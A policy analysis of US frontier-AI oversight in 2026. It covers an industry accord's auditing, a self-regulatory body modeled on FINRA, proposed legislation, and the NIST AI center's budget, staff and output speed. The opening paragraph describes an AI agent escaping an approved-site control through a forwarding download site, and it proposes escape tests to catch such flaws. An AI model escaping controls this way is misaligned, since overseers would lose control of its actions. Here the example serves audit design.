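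A careful auditor can still pass a badly designed control. Suppose the approved list includes a software download site that can forward requests to other addresses. An agent could use the site to escape even though the company followed every part of its standard. An evaluator might find this flaw by telling a capable agent to try to escape. Auditors of public companies' financial controls must assess both the design and the operation of those controls, but the accord does not clearly require both.

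Under the December schedule, the companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor could therefore spend January helping to write the standards and then have to judge its own work. To prevent this kind of conflict, federal law bars accounting firms from designing financial information systems for public companies they audit. No federal body licenses AI safety auditors, but NIST could help because it already runs a voluntary program that accredits private testing laboratories.

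The Justice Department has provided another possible yardstick. On 3 December it issued guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials emphasized controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. This gives companies some reason to adopt controls that would convince a prosecutor, but prosecutors normally look at a compliance program only after they suspect a crime.

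### Self-regulation on the model of finance

Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such organizations are common in finance, where Clayton has spent much of his career. The best known in the United States is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision.

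| | Brokerage firms | An AI organization without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA, with SEC approval for most important changes | The member companies |
| Who enforces them? | FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them | The organization, as far as its members agree |
| What does the government supervise? | The SEC inspects FINRA, hears appeals and can change its rules | Nothing, unless the companies invite it to |
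| Can a firm refuse to join? | Generally not, if it deals with the public | Yes |

The main arguments for an AI version are speed and expertise. The six companies agreed on their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing the accord, while NIST's guidance on misuse has been in draft since 2024. A private body could tighten a standard within days of an incident. Its members employ the engineers who know how agents get around restrictions, and they might share embarrassing failures with each other more readily than with the government.

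OpenAI's leaders have suggested a more ambitious form of self-regulation. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase. A self-regulatory organization could administer these limits, though each member would be tempted to exceed them first.

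That temptation is part of a wider conflict of interest. Each company would benefit from a minimum standard that it already meets, and the six together might prefer rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. The result would be the regulatory capture that the Force's charter requires it to prevent.

American accountants largely regulated their own auditing until 2002. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded by creating a board, under SEC supervision, to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. The SEC now plans to ease some of the post-Enron audit rules, and accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. An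 AI auditor that hopes a company will hire it again also has a reason to be lenient, and no government board will inspect its work.

The lack of statutory backing is the more serious weakness. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, but an AI company could leave a voluntary organization and release its next model the same day. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also violate antitrust law, and only Congress can give them a secure exemption. The example of finance therefore supports letting the companies draft technical standards but gives little support to a system in which nobody can reject a weak standard or make companies comply.

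### Compulsory alternatives

Amodei has since outlined legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. The legislation would let the government block risky training. It might also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

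Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This is partly fair, because a large company can absorb the cost of testing and delay more easily than a small one. But the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which the company would have little reason to want if its only aim were to hold back rivals. The administration seems unlikely to help pass it. In September, Clayton had already rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying that no American should think it "a good strategy", as Riley reports.

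Under the accord, a company whose auditor finds serious failures can keep training while its board decides what to do. Amodei's law would let the government intervene at that point. The Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would make companies submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing but would set no passing score. Compulsory testing would still need standards, because officials with the power to block risky training would have to decide how much risk is too much, and a developer could challenge their decision in court if they stated no basis for it.

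## Staff, money and speed

The six companies that signed the accord can pay their auditors out of revenue, while NIST's center for testing frontier models has about $10 million a year. NIST has also been slow to finish work that needed little money, so the center's small budget, a common explanation for how little it publishes, may not be the only cause.

### The center's money and NIST's AI money

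Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, including "up to $10,000,000" for the center, according to the statement that accompanied the appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, gives the same $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The post also describes the whole $55 million as the center's operating budget, which overstates that budget more than fivefold.

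Most of the figures below come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Fiscal years start in October of the year before.

| Fiscal year | All NIST work on AI | Positions, all AI work | The center's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0 million | 81 | $10 million |
| 2026 | $56.0 million | 93 | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 (request) | $73.0 million | 127 | $27 million |

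The position counts cover all of NIST's AI work, so the center's own staff is smaller. The 2027 request includes 34 extra positions to expand the center. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million in the first year, and most of the other $11 million would go to expenses such as research contracts, outside services and equipment.

NIST's overall budget rose from $1,157 million in 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 money was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, its research budget fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). President Trump had proposed a much deeper cut, which Congress rejected. For 2027 he requested $729 million. Under that request, the center would grow while most of NIST's other research shrank.

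Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 a House committee approved his bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte's figure is close to what Britain spends. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported funding of about £66 million a year, or a little under $90 million, and a technical staff of more than 100. Its budget was therefore eight or nine times the American center's, although Britain's economy is much smaller.

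The gap in real resources is probably narrower than the gap in budgets. The American center borrows experts from other agencies through its taskforce, and their salaries appear in those agencies' budgets. It also gets private benchmarks through agreements with organizations such as RAND and Scale AI, according to NIST. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and their own agencies can call them back.

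### Job losses and changes of leadership

NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, a loss of 8%. The number of AI positions grew over the same period, so the cuts fell on other parts of the agency, including the program that tests encryption products before federal agencies may use them. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the program had made progress "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that its queue would be in much better shape without the cuts.

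CISA did worse, losing about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, after the start of 2025. When Trump sent Congress his budget proposals for 2027, CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, had been running on temporary funding since October 2025, according to MeriTalk. Temporary funding usually continues existing programs and rarely allows new ones, which is awkward for an agency with new tasks in AI.

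The Department of Energy's spending on AI risk is much harder to determine, because some of the work is classified and the department uses the same experts and computers for its weapons program. Federal spending on the use of AI is easier to see. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in federally backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is about 185 times Trump's request for the center.

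The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and it lost two more between April and July 2026. Arvind Raman, who then took over as acting head, had been NIST's director for only two months and was still running the rest of the agency. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The center has since released its draft guide to uplift studies, but NIST lists no model assessments after September.

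### How long a document takes

The table shows the rounded number of months NIST took to produce four of its AI documents, counting from when Congress or the White House asked for the work.

| Document | Requested | Request to first draft | First draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework 1.0 | January 2021 | 15 months | 10 months |
| Generative AI profile | October 2023 | 6 months | 3 months |
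| Guide to misuse (AI 800-1) | October 2023 | 9 months | Not final after 28 months |
| Risk framework 2.0 | July 2025 | 17 months | Comments open until February 2027 |

AI developers work much faster than NIST. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, an average of one every two to three months. At that pace, a company would release about seven models in the time NIST took to draft version 2.0 of its framework.

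This matters more for the guide to misuse than for the framework. Advice to keep an inventory of AI systems stays current when a new model appears, but advice on testing whether a model can help a criminal goes out of date, because the tests have to keep up with what models can do. NIST finished its first draft on misuse before any AI model could build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish by itself. Mythos Preview was the first that could, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

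### How long a model assessment takes

The center is much quicker when it tests a model than when it writes guidance:

| Model | Announced | Weights available | Assessment published | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned by 27 July | 23 July | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | 17 September | 34 |

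The center's report on GLM-5.2 came out about a month after the model's release, roughly halfway through the 59 days before Z.ai replaced it. A month is long enough for criminals to download a model and start using it. The center evaluated Kimi K3 faster because it shared the work with the British institute and ran only a few tests.

Companies with far more money were not always quicker than the center. Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, 12 days after the center published its own. The two studies were not identical, and Anthropic had no obligation to do one, but a $10 million center can evidently keep up with such companies on a narrow subject.

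Testing also accounts for only part of the delay. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 work 22 days after the model's release and published nine days later. More testers would not have shortened those nine days.

### Three days in December

NIST's fastest response to AI in 2026 came from its cryptographers. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. Three days later, on 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security" of its standards.

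Some encryption methods rely on how hard it is to find the point in a lattice nearest to a given position. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers expect these methods to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure. This structure makes the methods efficient but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

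Claude found a quantum attack on some problems of this kind that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that its cost grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the cost of earlier attacks. This sounds fatal for the standards, but a cost that grows slowly can start out enormous. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³):

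| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,744 steps |

The new attack beats earlier ones at the larger size, but a standard that uses the smaller size is no weaker than before. The real result is similar. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking NIST's current standards with the new attack would take "vastly more computation" than with the best earlier ones. The group expects the attack to improve soon, so NIST may have to revisit the question.

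The three-day figure slightly overstates NIST's speed. Anthropic had given the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, and the panel published its assessment on the same day as the papers. NIST could therefore build on two weeks of work by outside experts. It isn't clear whether NIST also saw the results early.

Even so, most agencies could not have used that head start. When the papers appeared, NIST had staff who could understand them and knew whom to ask. It began its search for quantum-resistant methods in 2016, and its staff spent years studying attacks on the candidates. They discuss new attacks with outside cryptographers on a public mailing list, the *pqc forum*. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program, which covers more than cryptography, has 199 positions, more than twice as many as all its AI work.

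The existing standard helped at least as much. ML-KEM specifies the exact sizes that users may choose, so NIST only had to determine whether the new attack made any of them too easy to break. NIST has no equivalent standard for frontier models. If someone found a new way to get dangerous help from one, the center could measure how well the method worked, but it would have no standard to judge the model against.

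A finished standard also gives people something to switch to when older technology proves weak. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies wrote that NIST's newer standards do not share these weaknesses, and that both would move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The government could urge everyone else to do the same because the replacement already existed.

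NIST spent six years searching for that replacement before it chose the method behind ML-KEM in July 2022, and it published the standard in August 2024. Its guide to the transition, first released as a draft in November 2024, was still a draft in August 2026. NIST's cryptographers therefore produce documents no faster than its AI staff. They could answer in three days because they had already done the slow work.

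### Too little money, or a slow process?

The best evidence that money limits the center is NIST's target for published reports on frontier models. NIST aims for eight a year with the 2027 increase and four without it. It also lists four model assessments for fiscal year 2026. An agency asking for money has a strong incentive to promise more output, but the estimate is believable because each new model needs testers and computing time. The queue for encryption testing is similar evidence, because that is the same kind of work and it slowed down when staff left.

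A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for the delays in guidance. NIST had more money and more positions for AI in 2026 than in 2025, yet its guide on AI misuse made no progress after comments on the second draft closed. Finishing it would have taken a few people some months of editing, and NIST had the money for that.

In fiscal year 2025 NIST also committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it received for AI, and the staff in its 81 AI positions worked the equivalent of 67 full-time years. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the center may have spent its own share in full. But hiring seems to have been an obstacle even where Congress had provided the funds. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. The best-paid scientists in its 2027 request would earn about $169,000, far less than leading AI companies offer.

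A consensus process would take time at any budget. NIST allowed two months for comments on the second misuse draft and on version 2.0 of the framework, and is allowing three for the guide to uplift studies. Comment periods for two drafts therefore take four to six months, not counting the time needed to read the comments and revise the text. A developer may release two models in that time. NIST could shorten the comment periods, but small organizations would find it harder to take part, and the advice would probably be worse.

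The need for consensus can't be the whole explanation either. NIST drafted the generative AI profile, took public comments and published the final version in nine months, because President Biden's executive order had set a deadline of 270 days. The guide to misuse came from the same order and had reached its second draft when Trump revoked the order. After that NIST had no deadline for finishing the guide, and the center soon had a new name and a new mission. A change of priorities fits those dates better than a shortage of money or unusually slow consensus-building.

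More money would therefore probably pay for more model assessments, and some would be done sooner. It would help less with the guidance, because NIST would also need a deadline and a director who stays long enough to meet it.
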